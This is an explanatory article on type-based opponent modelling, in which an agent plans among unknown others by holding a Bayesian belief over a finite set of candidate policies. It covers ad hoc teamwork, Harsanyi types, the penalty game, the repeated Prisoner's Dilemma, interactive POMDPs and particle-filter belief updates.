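# Type-based opponent modelling: planning with a prior over a finite set of policies for other agents

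## The problem of planning among agents with unknown behaviour

Type-based opponent modelling is a method for choosing one agent's actions when it does not know beforehand how the other agents, human or machine, will behave. This planning agent works from a finite list of policies, which are complete rules of behaviour that the other agents might be following. It gives each policy a probability, revises the probabilities as it observes what the others do, and picks actions that do well on average under the updated probabilities. Game theorists call each candidate policy a type. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace the word "opponent" to early research on competitive games such as chess, and many researchers still use it for any agent they model, including teammates.

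A robot joining an unfamiliar soccer team has to plan without knowing how its teammates will behave. Teams at RoboCup, the international robot soccer competition, normally share a communication protocol and an agreed way of dividing the field. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka et al., 2010) describes a hypothetical pick-up match in which several groups bring robots without coordinating their programs. A newcomer has to find out quickly whether the team has a goalkeeper, and take that role if it has none. If its teammates are weaker players, it should go to the ball more often. It cannot reprogram them, and they may not even represent themselves as part of a team.

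Stone and colleagues named this problem ad hoc teamwork and posed it as a challenge to AI researchers. They also proposed a way to compare two individual agents on a team task. The evaluator removes a random member from a team that can do the task, puts each candidate in the empty place in turn, and adds up each candidate's scores over many tasks and teams.

Ad hoc teamwork assumes that all agents want the same outcome. Albrecht (2015), in *Utilising Policy Types for Effective Ad Hoc Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, drops this assumption and calls the wider problem ad hoc coordination. One of his examples is a robot that helps care home residents, who do the same daily task in different ways and leave little time for trial and error. Another is a trading agent that must buy a set amount of a commodity from strangers, who may prefer to keep their strategies secret. Market law may also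 forbid any agreement in advance.

### Games, policies and best responses

In a repeated game, the same agents play a one-round game repeatedly. In each round, every agent chooses an action and receives a payoff that depends on everyone's actions. A stochastic game adds a state, such as the positions of the players on a field, and the agents' joint action affects both the payoffs and the next state. An agent's history is the sequence of actions and observations it has seen so far. A policy, called a "behaviour strategy" in game theory, is a rule that gives a probability for each action after each history. The behaviour a fixed policy produces can vary widely. For example, "repeat whatever the other player did last" is one unchanging policy, but the actions it produces change whenever the other player's do.

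Much of the literature gives earlier payoffs more weight. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the discounted return from payoffs $r_0, r_1, r_2, \ldots$ is $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The expected discounted return is the average of this sum over the randomness in the game and the policies. A payoff twenty rounds away is weighted at about 36% of the same payoff now when $\gamma = 0.95$, and at about 0.3% when $\gamma = 0.75$.

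A best response is a policy that maximises an agent's expected return given the other agents' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

### Why equilibrium and learning from scratch both fall short

Computing an equilibrium looks like the principled way to act among strangers. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a small game in which it fails to settle the matter. Two players with identical payoffs each choose one of three actions, called left, middle and right below. With the penalty for a mismatch set at −20, both players receive:

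| Planning agent | Partner plays left | Partner plays middle | Partner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | −20 |
| Middle | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Right | −20 | 0 | 10 |

This "penalty game" has three equilibria in which neither player randomises. Both choose left, both choose middle, or both choose right. The left and right equilibria are tied for best, and the game's symmetry gives no reason to prefer one over the other. If one player aims for left and the other for right, each loses 20.

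The partner may also not be playing an equilibrium. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, object that the equilibrium concept assumes perfectly rational players, which is hard to justify when one knows nothing about how the others behave. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, add that an equilibrium specifies a policy for every agent, but the designer controls only one.

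Equilibrium play is well justified in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because it secures the value of the game whatever the opponent does. Two-player poker is such a game, but *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) calls the approach pessimistic because it prepares for a perfect opponent and forgoes gains available against a flawed one. Equilibrium play has no such guarantee in the penalty game, where going left is part of a best equilibrium but incurs a penalty of 20 if the partner goes right.

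Learning the other agent's policy from scratch is hard because there are so many possible policies. A round of Rock-Paper-Scissors has nine outcomes, so in a three-round match a player may have to act after any of 1 + 9 + 81 = 91 histories, including the empty one at the start. A deterministic policy picks one of three actions after each history, so there are $3^{91}$ such policies, about $2.6 \times 10^{43}$, and infinitely many policies once randomising is allowed. During the match, the planning agent sees what the policy does after only three of the 91 histories. To predict what it would do after the other 88, the agent has to assume something about how behaviour carries over from one situation to another.

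Some learning methods make that assumption implicitly. Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, predicts the other agent's next action from the frequencies of its past ones, so it misses the pattern entirely when a player copies its opponent's last move. More flexible learners need more data, which is scarce. Southey and colleagues expect at most two or three hundred hands against a human poker player, and Texas hold'em is so large that the same decision point will almost never come up twice.

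### The method in four steps

The type-based method makes its assumption openly, by committing to a small number of points in the space of policies.

1. List candidate policies for each other agent. This is the candidate set, and each policy in it is a type.
2. Assign a prior, the probabilities given to the types before anything is observed.
3. Update the prior after each observation. The result is the planning agent's belief.
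4. Choose actions that maximise expected return under the belief.

Bayes' rule does the work in the third step. For a type $\theta$ and a history $h$,

$$P(\theta \mid h) = \frac{P(h \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(h \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}.$$

Here $P(\theta)$ is the prior and $P(h \mid \theta)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions $h$ under type $\theta$. A type gains probability when the observed actions are more likely under it than under the other types.

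Suppose the planning agent in the penalty game considers two types of partner. One plays left 80% of the time and right 20%, and the other does the reverse. Each has prior probability one half, so the partner's next move is equally likely to be left or right. Playing left has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, playing right has the same, and middle is worth 0, so the planning agent plays middle. If the partner goes left, the belief in the left-leaning type rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and the probability of left on the next round rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Left is now worth 6.8 − 6.4 = 0.4, so one observation changes the agent's choice from middle to left. With a penalty of −100, no amount of evidence would change the choice, because left would be worth 8 − 20 = −12 even if the agent were certain that its partner was the left-leaning type.

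The example is easy because neither type reacts to what the planning agent does. Against a type that does react, an action earns a payoff, but it may also reveal evidence about the partner and influences what the partner does later. Weighing these effects together is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which a single agent acts without seeing part of the state, here the other agent's type. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier formulated the problem this way and added uncertainty about the game's payoffs and transitions. They found the exact solution computationally intractable in general and used approximations.

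Each type is a complete rule for behaviour, so the planning agent can predict what the other agent will do even in situations that have never come up. For Rock-Paper-Scissors against a human, Albrecht suggests candidates such as "play the other player's previous action" and "play what would have won the last round". A few observations can be enough to tell such rules apart, while a learner without a list of candidates would still be gathering statistics. This speed comes entirely from the list, and if the list omits the other agent's actual policy, the planning agent can quickly become confident in wrong predictions.

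### From Harsanyi's types to one agent's payoff

The idea of a type comes from economics. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered two firms competing on price, neither of which knows the other's costs or financial resources. The first firm's price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on without end. Modelling these beliefs directly requires probability distributions over probability distributions, at every level.

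To avoid an endless sequence of beliefs about beliefs, Harsanyi gathered everything that a firm privately knows (its costs, its resources and its information about the rival) into a single "attribute vector". Each possible value of the vector is a type of that firm. He then imagined a lottery before the game that draws a type for each player from one joint distribution. Every player knows the distribution but sees only its own type, and from these it can compute the conditional probabilities of the others' types. The players then know the rules of the game and lack only the outcome of some chance moves, which standard game theory could already handle.

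Harsanyi's proposal assumes that every player knows the probability distribution over types. Albrecht and colleagues report, from a conversation with the game theorist Reinhard Selten, that this assumption was the centre of the controversy over the proposal at the time. Real firms have no such distribution to consult, and two of them may hold beliefs that no single distribution could have produced. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968), Harsanyi showed that his theory extends to these "inconsistent" games, but argued for assuming consistency unless there is a special reason against it. Selten had meanwhile suggested a variant with a separate player for every type, which does not need a common distribution. Harsanyi's default is defensible as a convention for economic models, but there is little reason to adopt it for a robot among strangers,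 where nobody knows the true distribution.

Game theorists then asked what happens when players learn. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied repeated games in which every player holds a belief over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best response. They gave conditions under which play approaches a Nash equilibrium, and treated what any one player earned along the way as secondary to how the whole group behaved.

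AI researchers also used beliefs about opponents, but for a different goal. Carmel and Markovitch (1998) built an agent that holds a distribution over a set of opponent models and values each action by its long-run contribution to both payoff and knowledge of the opponent. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this exploration method outperformed the alternatives they tried. Their 1999 work represented the types as deterministic finite state machines.

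Chalkiadakis and Boutilier made explicit the change of goal from reaching the best equilibrium to earning reward. Several learning methods of the time steered players towards the best equilibrium regardless of the reward lost along the way. In a noisy version of the penalty game with the penalty at −20, these methods reached it in virtually all of 30 runs but collected significantly less discounted reward than two Bayesian planners. At $\gamma = 0.95$, one of those planners ended in a best equilibrium in only 14 of the 30 runs. The comparison is limited as evidence for the type-based method because both players always ran the same algorithm, so the planners were never tested with an unfamiliar partner. Also, at $\gamma = 0.75$, a general-purpose learner that kept no beliefs about its partner outscored one of the Bayesian planners.

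In poker, a player must also plan without seeing the opponent's cards. Southey and colleagues (2005) drew 1,000 candidate opponent strategies from a prior at the start of each 200-hand trial and kept the same candidates throughout. In a miniature game with a six-card deck, against opponents drawn from the same prior, their players clearly outperformed a leading program that modelled opponents by counting frequencies. They warned that this was the best possible case for a Bayesian player. In full Texas hold'em, the advantage shrank to almost nothing. They also assumed that the opponent never adapts from one hand to the next, which they called unrealistic.

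The method then proved well suited to ad hoc teamwork. Barrett, Stone and Kraus (2011), in *Empirical Evaluation of Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Pursuit Domain*, tested a version of it in a grid world where a team of agents chases a prey. They argued that the need for ad hoc teamwork would grow as agents stay in service longer and meet partners their developers never anticipated. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues later ran tests with more than 40 previously unknown teams in the pursuit task and seven in simulated robot soccer.

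In work first published in 2013, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy combined the two traditions in a method called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination. It takes the formula that defines equilibrium in Harsanyi's games, extends it to count future payoffs, and uses it as a best-response rule for one agent. They measure success by flexibility, which is the average probability that the agent completes its task across different combinations of other agents, and by efficiency, which is the payoff it earns relative to the time it takes. The method doesn't require the other agents to hold beliefs, let alone share the planning agent's prior. It doesn't require anyone to know the true distribution of types either, because the agent works from a list of types that its user supplies.

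## What counts as a type

To define a type formally, let $H$ be the set of possible histories and $A_j$ the set of actions open to another agent $j$. A type for agent $j$ is a function

$$\theta_j : H \times A_j \to [0,1] \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{a \in A_j} \theta_j(a \mid h) = 1 \ \text{ for every } h \in H,$$

where $\theta_j(a \mid h)$ is the probability of action $a$ after history $h$. In the games that Albrecht and colleagues analyse, everyone sees everything, so a history lists all the states and joint actions up to now. They suggest thinking of a type as a "blackbox programme". The planning agent puts in a history and gets back probabilities, and it makes no difference whether the program is a lookup table, a neural network or a few rules written by an expert. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, used the same kind of function for their players'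 strategies.

Harsanyi's types also included preferences, and Albrecht and colleagues keep a payoff function in their formal definition. The planning agent does not need it, because the other agents' preferences affect its return only through their actions. Two agents with opposite goals count as the same type if they would act the same way after every history.

Agents sometimes see different things. In poker, for example, a player's decisions depend on cards that nobody else can see. Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter (2023), in *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning*, define a type as a function of the other agent's own observations and actions. Even if the planning agent knows the type, it cannot look up the next action's probability, because it cannot see all of that history. It needs a joint belief about the state, the other agents' policies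 and their histories, and the space of such beliefs grows exponentially with the number of agents and the planning horizon.

### Joint types

When there are several other agents, a joint type assigns one function to each of them. Given the joint type and the history, the agents randomise independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual action probabilities. The prior over joint types need not factor this way. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) uses a separate, independent belief about each opponent. Schwartz and colleagues put the prior on a list of joint policies, which allows any correlation between the agents' types.

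Suppose a soccer robot has two unfamiliar teammates, and exactly one of them runs a goalkeeper program. An independent prior that gives each teammate a one-half chance of being the goalkeeper puts probability 1/4 on having two goalkeepers and 1/4 on having none. A correlated prior can rule out both cases, so when the robot sees one teammate run to the goal, it can infer the other's role too. But with four other agents and ten types each, a correlated belief needs 10,000 numbers, while an independent one needs 40.

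Albrecht and colleagues defend independence by arguing that each type can depend on the whole history, so the agents may still respond to one another's past actions. This defence is weaker for agents that share a plan or communicate privately, as soccer teams do.

### Two meanings of "stationary"

A type is stationary in the sense that the function $\theta_j$ stays the same throughout the interaction. Many researchers use "stationary" more narrowly, for a policy that depends only on the current state. Lloyd Shapley considered such policies, also known as Markov policies, in his original 1953 work on stochastic games. Zhu and Lin assume that every opponent in their route-planning experiments follows a Markov policy. They call this "a strong assumption" because such opponents ignore the past and do not learn.

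The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much the Markov assumption can rule out. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other player 0. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects and from then on always defects. Both are fixed rules, but neither is Markov, because the game has only one state and a Markov policy therefore has to cooperate with the same probability in every round.

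Suppose the planning agent's candidate set contains only Markov policies. The agent believes its partner will cooperate in the current round with some probability $p$, and under every candidate the agent's own choice has no effect on later rounds. Cooperating is worth $3p$ and defecting is worth $5p + (1-p) = 1 + 4p$, which is always more, so the agent defects in every round. Against either tit-for-tat or grim trigger, with a discount factor of 0.95, it earns 5 + 19 = 24, while steady cooperation would have earned 60. More evidence doesn't correct the mistake, because the partner defects in every round after the first and the agent learns to predict accurately the defection it has provoked.

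A designer can get around the restriction by enlarging the state. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both become Markov if the state includes the last joint action, because tit-for-tat needs only the other player's last move and grim trigger keeps cooperating only if both players cooperated in the previous round. But with two players and two actions each, recording the last $n$ rounds multiplies the number of states by $4^n$, which is over a million for ten rounds. Markov types simplify planning because an agent that knew which Markov policies the others followed could treat their behaviour as part of the environment's randomness and solve an ordinary one-agent problem.

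Tit-for-tat and grim trigger also make identical predictions as long as the planning agent cooperates, but they respond differently once it has defected. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that defects in the first round and then cooperates earns 59.15, almost as much as the 60 from never defecting. Against grim trigger, an agent that defects in the first round can earn at most 24 in total. The only histories that distinguish two types can therefore be ones the planning agent has good reason to avoid, so a type has to specify behaviour after every history, not just the likely ones.

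### Learners, retrained agents and agents that read code

A learning algorithm with fixed code counts as a type because the same experience always leads to the same action probabilities, even though its behaviour changes as it gathers experience. Albrecht and colleagues explicitly count learners as types. One of their simulations, in a game with 10 actions and 100 states, used three reinforcement-learning algorithms as types. Their random exploration rate fell steadily from 70% at round 1,000 to zero at round 2,000. This schedule fits the definition because the length of the history gives the round number.

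A learning agent counts as a single type only if the history contains everything it learns from. Suppose a developer retrains the other agent between episodes, which are separate runs of the task. The agent then follows one fixed function in one episode and a different one in the next, so a type defined on the history of a single episode doesn't cover both. Some methods allow for such changes. Albrecht and Stone list a 2016 method by He and colleagues in which the other agent may change type between episodes but not during one. If the other agent may have changed type, the planning agent should not start a new episode as confident about that type as it was at the end of the last one.

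If the retraining follows a fixed procedure and uses only data from earlier episodes with the planning agent, one can join the episodes into a single long history and treat the other agent and its training procedure together as one large type. This does not work if the developer adds outside data or rewrites the program by hand.

An agent that reads the planning agent's code causes a different problem. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the partner might inspect the planning agent's program and cooperate only if that program will cooperate. There is no history yet, so any type gives a fixed probability $p$ that the partner cooperates. By the arithmetic above, defecting is better whatever $p$ is, so the planning agent defects. The partner foresees this and defects too, and each receives 1, whereas a program that cooperated would have received 3.

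For any one planning program, the partner's behaviour is still a function of the history, but that function can change when the planning program changes. The best-response calculation treats it as fixed. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) exclude such cases by assuming that no agent can directly observe or manipulate another agent's model. This assumption is easy to accept for human partners but harder to accept for programs whose code is public.

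An agent that switches at random between simple behaviours can be described either as changing type or as having one larger type that contains the behaviours and the switching between them. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy faced this choice in experiments with human players, who may move between several simple rules during a game. They used what they call a mixed type distribution, which draws a new type in every round, rather than a pure distribution, which fixes one type for the whole game.

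A partner that tosses a fair coin each round to choose between "always A" and "always B" can be described as a single type that plays A with probability one half after every history, or as a sequence of types, with the hidden type redrawn each round. Both descriptions give the same predictions. But a planning agent that considers only "always A" and "always B", and assumes that the partner sticks to one of them, will rule out both once it has seen both actions. Either the types or the agent's belief update must therefore allow for switching.

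### A belief over types is itself a policy

A similar choice arises for an agent that never switches. Suppose the other agent picks a type privately before the game and keeps to it. At each history $h$, the planning agent can average its candidates' predictions, weighting each type by its current probability:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid h)\,\theta(a \mid h).$$

$\bar\pi$ gives a probability for every action after every history, so it is itself a policy. *Belief Learning*, an encyclopaedia article on learning in games, calls it a "reduced form" of the belief. By a version of Harold Kuhn's theorem, whatever policy the planning agent follows, it assigns the same probability to every course of play if it is certain of $\bar\pi$ as it would if it held the full belief.

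The proof is short. With $P(h \mid \theta)$ again the likelihood, the belief as a whole gives the other agent's actions in $h$ the probability $\sum_\theta P(\theta)P(h \mid \theta)$. Dividing the probability of $h$ followed by $a$ by the probability of $h$ gives the prediction for the next action:

$$\frac{\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(h \mid \theta)\,\theta(a \mid h)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,P(h \mid \theta')} = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h)\,\theta(a \mid h) = \bar\pi(a \mid h).$$

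The first equality is Bayes' rule. If we multiply these predictions along a whole history, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, and the product is the history's probability under the original belief.

The two candidate partners in the penalty game play left 80% and 20% of the time, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. The reduced form depends on the history, playing left with probability 0.5 in the first round, 0.68 after one left and about 0.76 after two. The planning agent therefore forecasts as if its partner were becoming more likely to play left, although neither candidate ever changes. If the partner chose between the same two rules afresh in every round, the probability would stay at 0.5, because the weights in the average would remain at their prior values.

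The equivalence also holds for infinitely many types. Suppose the partner plays left with a fixed but unknown probability $q$ in every round, and the planning agent considers all values of $q$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. After $t$ rounds, its forecast puts weight $t/(t+2)$ on the observed frequency of left and the remaining weight on one half. After three lefts in a row, the forecast is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. This is fictitious play, the frequency-counting rule from 1951. So a method that appears to keep no list of candidates can be equivalent to a belief over a very restricted list, in which every candidate ignores the past.

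An observer of play cannot distinguish a partner that secretly chose one of several rules from one that follows their reduced form $\bar\pi$, so good predictions are weak evidence that the listed types correspond to anything inside the other agent. The list is useful in practice because it needs only a few programs and a weight for each, whereas writing down $\bar\pi$ directly would take a separate set of probabilities for every history.

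With several other agents, the reduced form may have to describe them jointly. In the goalkeeper example, the planning robot is sure that exactly one teammate will go to the goal but doesn't know which. No pair of independently randomised policies gives that prediction, so the reduced form has to treat the two teammates as a single player who chooses both actions.

### Automata, parameters and agents with beliefs

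The definition allows far more functions than anyone could list or store, so researchers often restrict the form a type can take. One option is a finite automaton, or finite state controller, which has a limited number of internal nodes. Each node specifies an action, or probabilities for several actions, and each new observation determines the next node. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger each need two nodes. A planning agent can add the current node to its own description of the state instead of keeping a long history.

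A finite-state machine cannot represent every type. A rule that copies whichever action the other player has used more often has to keep track of the lead, which can exceed any fixed number of nodes in a game without a fixed end. Listing every machine also becomes impractical as nodes are added. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 64 ways to fill in a deterministic two-node machine from a given starting node, and 312.5 million for five nodes, though many of these behave identically. Albrecht and Stone note that learning a machine from observed behaviour is NP-complete even if an approximate answer will do, so no known method solves every case efficiently. If the machines are deterministic, one slip by a human player also rules out the correct candidate.

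Panella and Gmytrasiewicz (2015), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Learning of Other Agents' Policies in Interactive POMDPs*, allow random actions and place no limit on the number of nodes in a controller. Their prior gives exponentially less weight to each additional node, so the learned controllers grow only as needed to explain the observed behaviour. They tested the method on a two-agent version of the tiger problem, in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before deciding which to open. The other agent's optimal controller had three, five or seven nodes, depending on how well that agent could hear. Over 40 trials per setting, the planning agent earned more reward when it had observed the other agent for longer, and the seven-node controller took the most observation to learn. The planning agent finished learning before it began to interact, so the experiment does not test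 partners that adapt while the agent is still learning about them.

Parameterised types replace a list of separate rules with one rule that has adjustable numbers, such as how readily a poker player bluffs. Each setting of the numbers is a type. Southey and colleagues used beliefs over continuous parameters of this kind to model poker players. Albrecht and Stone (2017) combined the two approaches by using a finite set of types and estimating the parameters within each one. After every new action, their method selects some of the types and revises the parameter estimates for those types.

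Parameters can describe small differences between agents that a short list of types would miss. But if the parameters are continuous, the sum in Bayes' rule becomes an integral, which usually has no simple solution. Limiting each parameter to a few values avoids the integral but multiplies the number of types. Three parameters with ten values each already make 1,000. Tuning also can't turn a rule that ignores the past into tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

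The most elaborate candidates are the intentional models of interactive POMDPs, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005. An interactive POMDP adds models of the other agents to the hidden part of the state. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) defines an intentional model as containing the other agent's beliefs, actions, possible observations and rewards, its understanding of how the world changes and produces observations, and its optimality criterion. The planning agent predicts the other agent by solving that agent's own planning problem. The other agent's beliefs may include beliefs about the planning agent, which may in turn include beliefs about the other agent, and so on. Models without such beliefs and preferences, including finite state controllers and fictitious play, are called subintentional.

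If the payoffs change, an intentional model lets the planning agent work out what the same beliefs and new rewards imply, whereas a policy copied from past behaviour may no longer apply. Intentional models can also represent a partner that acts on a mistaken idea of the planning agent. Their drawback is the computation that nesting requires. Practical versions stop at a fixed depth, where an agent treats everyone else as noise in the environment. Even so, if every agent considers ten models of the other at each of three levels, there are 1,000 planning problems at the bottom level alone.

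Deep nesting may not be worth the computation it requires. It assumes that the other agent plans optimally given its beliefs, and that each agent reasons one level deeper than the agent it is modelling. Albrecht and Stone cite a 2004 study by Colin Camerer and colleagues, who fitted a simpler model of nested reasoning to a large collection of games played by people and found an average depth of 1.5 levels. They also cite experiments by de Weerd and colleagues in which artificial agents gained little from reasoning beyond two levels. Those experiments covered repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiation, so deeper reasoning may still help in other settings.

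*Interactive POMDP Lite* (Hoang and Low, 2013) reduces computation to polynomial time by assuming that the other agent plans as if it could see the full state. Hoang and Low show that this assumption works well when agents have accurate sensors and controls, and report that overestimating the other agent's sensing ability made planning more robust.

An intentional model also gives action probabilities after every history the other agent could see, once its starting beliefs are fixed and its planning problem is solved. It is then a type in the sense defined here, with the reasoning behind the actions written out. Schwartz and colleagues leave that reasoning implicit by supplying the policies as functions and tracking the other agent's possible histories instead of its beliefs. This removes the nested planning problems, but the supplied policies must already account for how the other agent's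 beliefs about the planning agent affect its actions.

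## Updating the belief from observed behaviour

Once the planning agent has its candidate types and a prior, every action it sees changes the belief. Take first the case in which everyone sees all states and actions. Let $a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}$ be the other agent's actions so far, and let $h_k$ be the history just before action $a_k$. A type gives a probability to each action given the history before it, so the likelihood of the whole sequence is a product, and Bayes' rule becomes

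$$P(\theta \mid h_t) = \frac{P(\theta)\prod_{k=0}^{t-1}\theta(a_k \mid h_k)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\prod_{k=0}^{t-1}\theta'(a_k \mid h_k)}.$$

The full probability of a history also includes factors for the planning agent's own actions and the environment's random transitions. Given the history so far, these factors don't depend on the other agent's type, so they are the same for every type and cancel when the posterior is normalised. Albrecht and colleagues call the result the product posterior. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) describes Bayesian updating as the dominant way to infer a teammate's type, usually starting from a uniform prior.

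Suppose one type of partner cooperates with probability 0.9 in every round and another with probability 0.6, and the planning agent gives each a prior of one half. The partner cooperates five times. The likelihoods are $0.9^5 \approx 0.590$ and $0.6^5 \approx 0.078$, so the belief in the first type is 0.590 / 0.668 ≈ 0.88. The partner then defects once, which multiplies the likelihoods by 0.1 and 0.4, and the belief falls to about 0.655. The predicted probability of cooperation in the next round changes less than the belief, from 0.75 at the start to 0.87 after the five cooperations and 0.80 after the defection.

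Suppose the first type cooperates with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6. Each cooperation then multiplies the odds in favour of the first type by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each defection multiplies them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. One defection therefore lowers the odds enough to cancel between three and four cooperations.

After each action, the agent can multiply its current belief in each type by the probability that type gave to the action, then rescale the beliefs to sum to one, so it doesn't have to recompute the whole product every round. Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, because a particular sequence of a thousand fair coin tosses has a probability of about $10^{-301}$, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers not much smaller than that to zero.

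The belief may never settle on one type. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, two types cooperate as long as the planning agent does. After the agent defects, one type switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. If the partner switches at the first opportunity, an even prior gives the second type a posterior probability of 5/6. This probability then stays the same because both types now defect in every round. The agent's forecasts are perfect from then on, even though it hasn't identified the type. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem about learning guarantees accurate forecasts but doesn't guarantee that the agent will identify the type.

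### One impossible action

A type's likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gave to the observed actions, so a single zero makes its posterior probability zero, and no later evidence can raise it. Deterministic types are especially vulnerable because they give zero probability to every action but one. If a person plays tit-for-tat for fifty rounds and then presses the wrong button once, the update rules out tit-for-tat, however well it predicts the next fifty rounds. If every type has been ruled out this way, the denominator in Bayes' rule is also zero and the posterior is undefined.

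The usual remedy is to mix a little random play into each type, replacing $\theta(a \mid h)$ with $(1-\varepsilon)\,\theta(a \mid h) + \varepsilon/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a deterministic type assigns probability 0.95 to the action it predicts and 0.05 to the other. If the agent slips and takes the other action, the type's odds against a rival type that predicted that action fall by a factor of 19. One later round in which the type is right and the rival is wrong restores them. The drawback is that the planner has to allow for a slip in one round out of twenty, even with a partner that never slips.

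Tempering is a milder adjustment for actions whose probabilities the designer doesn't trust. It raises the likelihood of an action to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying it into the belief. With a power of 0.35, the defection in the example would divide the odds by about 1.6 instead of 4. A type that gives the observed action zero probability is still eliminated, since zero to any positive power is zero.

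### When the planning agent cannot see everything

In poker, the planning agent sees a bet but not the cards behind it, so it has to infer the opponent's type and hand together. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to hold a strong hand or a weak one. Suppose also that, whatever the hand, the opponent is equally likely to be a cautious player, who bets only on strong hands, or a bluffer, who always bets. After a bet, three combinations remain, each with probability 1/3: a cautious player with a strong hand, a bluffer with a strong hand, and a bluffer with a weak hand.

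After the bet, the chance that the opponent is a bluffer is 2/3, and so is the chance that the hand is strong. The two are no longer independent, because a cautious opponent certainly has a strong hand, while a bluffer has a strong hand only half the time. An agent that kept separate beliefs about the cards and the type would multiply their probabilities and assign 1/9 to a cautious opponent with a weak hand, a combination that the bet has ruled out.

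*Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) deals with this by keeping a separate belief about the state for each candidate model of the task and teammate. After each observation, the agent updates each of these beliefs and reweights the models by how probable each made the observation. This works when a teammate's behaviour depends only on the state. If it can also depend on what the teammate has privately seen and done, the belief has to cover that history too.

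Schwartz and colleagues therefore define the belief over triples: the state $s$, the other agents' private histories $g$, and their joint type $\theta$. Suppose the planning agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$, while the others take actions $a'$ and observe $o'$. Let $G(s', o, o' \mid s, a, a')$ be the probability, according to the environment's rules, of the next state and both sets of observations. The new belief is

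$$b_{t+1}(s',\, g a' o',\, \theta) \;\propto\; \sum_{s} b_t(s, g, \theta)\;\theta(a' \mid g)\;G(s', o, o' \mid s, a, a').$$

Here $g a' o'$ is the old private history with the latest actions and observations appended. The sum runs over the possible previous states. Each term multiplies the old belief by the chance that the others would have taken these actions and the chance that the world would have responded this way. The type $\theta$ is the same on both sides because it never changes. Summing the belief over all states and private histories gives the probability of each type. When the state and private histories are fully visible, only one of each is possible at each step, and the formula reduces to the product rule.

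The number of triples grows with every step, because each private history can continue in several ways. An agent with two actions and two possible observations has $4^t$ possible histories after $t$ steps. After ten steps that is about a million, and with 100 states and five types the belief has up to 524 million entries. Adding a second such agent raises the number of history combinations from a million to about a trillion. The planner can't discard the early part of a history, since a type like grim trigger may be reacting to something that happened in the first round. Writing the types as finite automata avoids this growth, because the belief can track each automaton's current node instead of the history.

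### Particle filtering

A particle filter approximates the belief with a limited number of samples. Each particle is a guess consisting of a state, a private history for each other agent, and a joint type. The share of particles with a given type estimates its probability.

In the version that Schwartz and colleagues use, all particles have equal weight. To update the belief, the program picks a particle, draws the other agents' actions from the policies in it, and simulates one step of the environment. It keeps the result if the simulated observation matches the real one and discards it otherwise. Types that make the real observation more likely produce more matches, so their share of the particles rises without the program computing a likelihood. Much of this work is already done during planning, because the planner simulates possible futures to choose an action and saves the particles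 from those simulations. After each real step, the program generates extra matches until it has slightly more than its target number of particles. The target was 100 particles for each second of planning time, which came to between 10 and 2,000 in their experiments.

If an observation has a chance of one in 10,000 under the current belief, the program needs about 10,000 simulations for each match. When few particles survive, a problem called particle depletion, the belief can lose whole types by chance. A type with a true probability of 1% is absent from a random set of 100 particles about 37% of the time. If the program draws new particles only from old ones, a lost type stays at zero for the rest of the episode, as if the observations had ruled it out. With 2,000 particles, the chance of losing the 1% type in one round of resampling is negligible, but repeated rounds can still gradually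 eliminate it. A designer can guard against this by reserving some particles for every type, or by starting again from the prior and replaying the observations.

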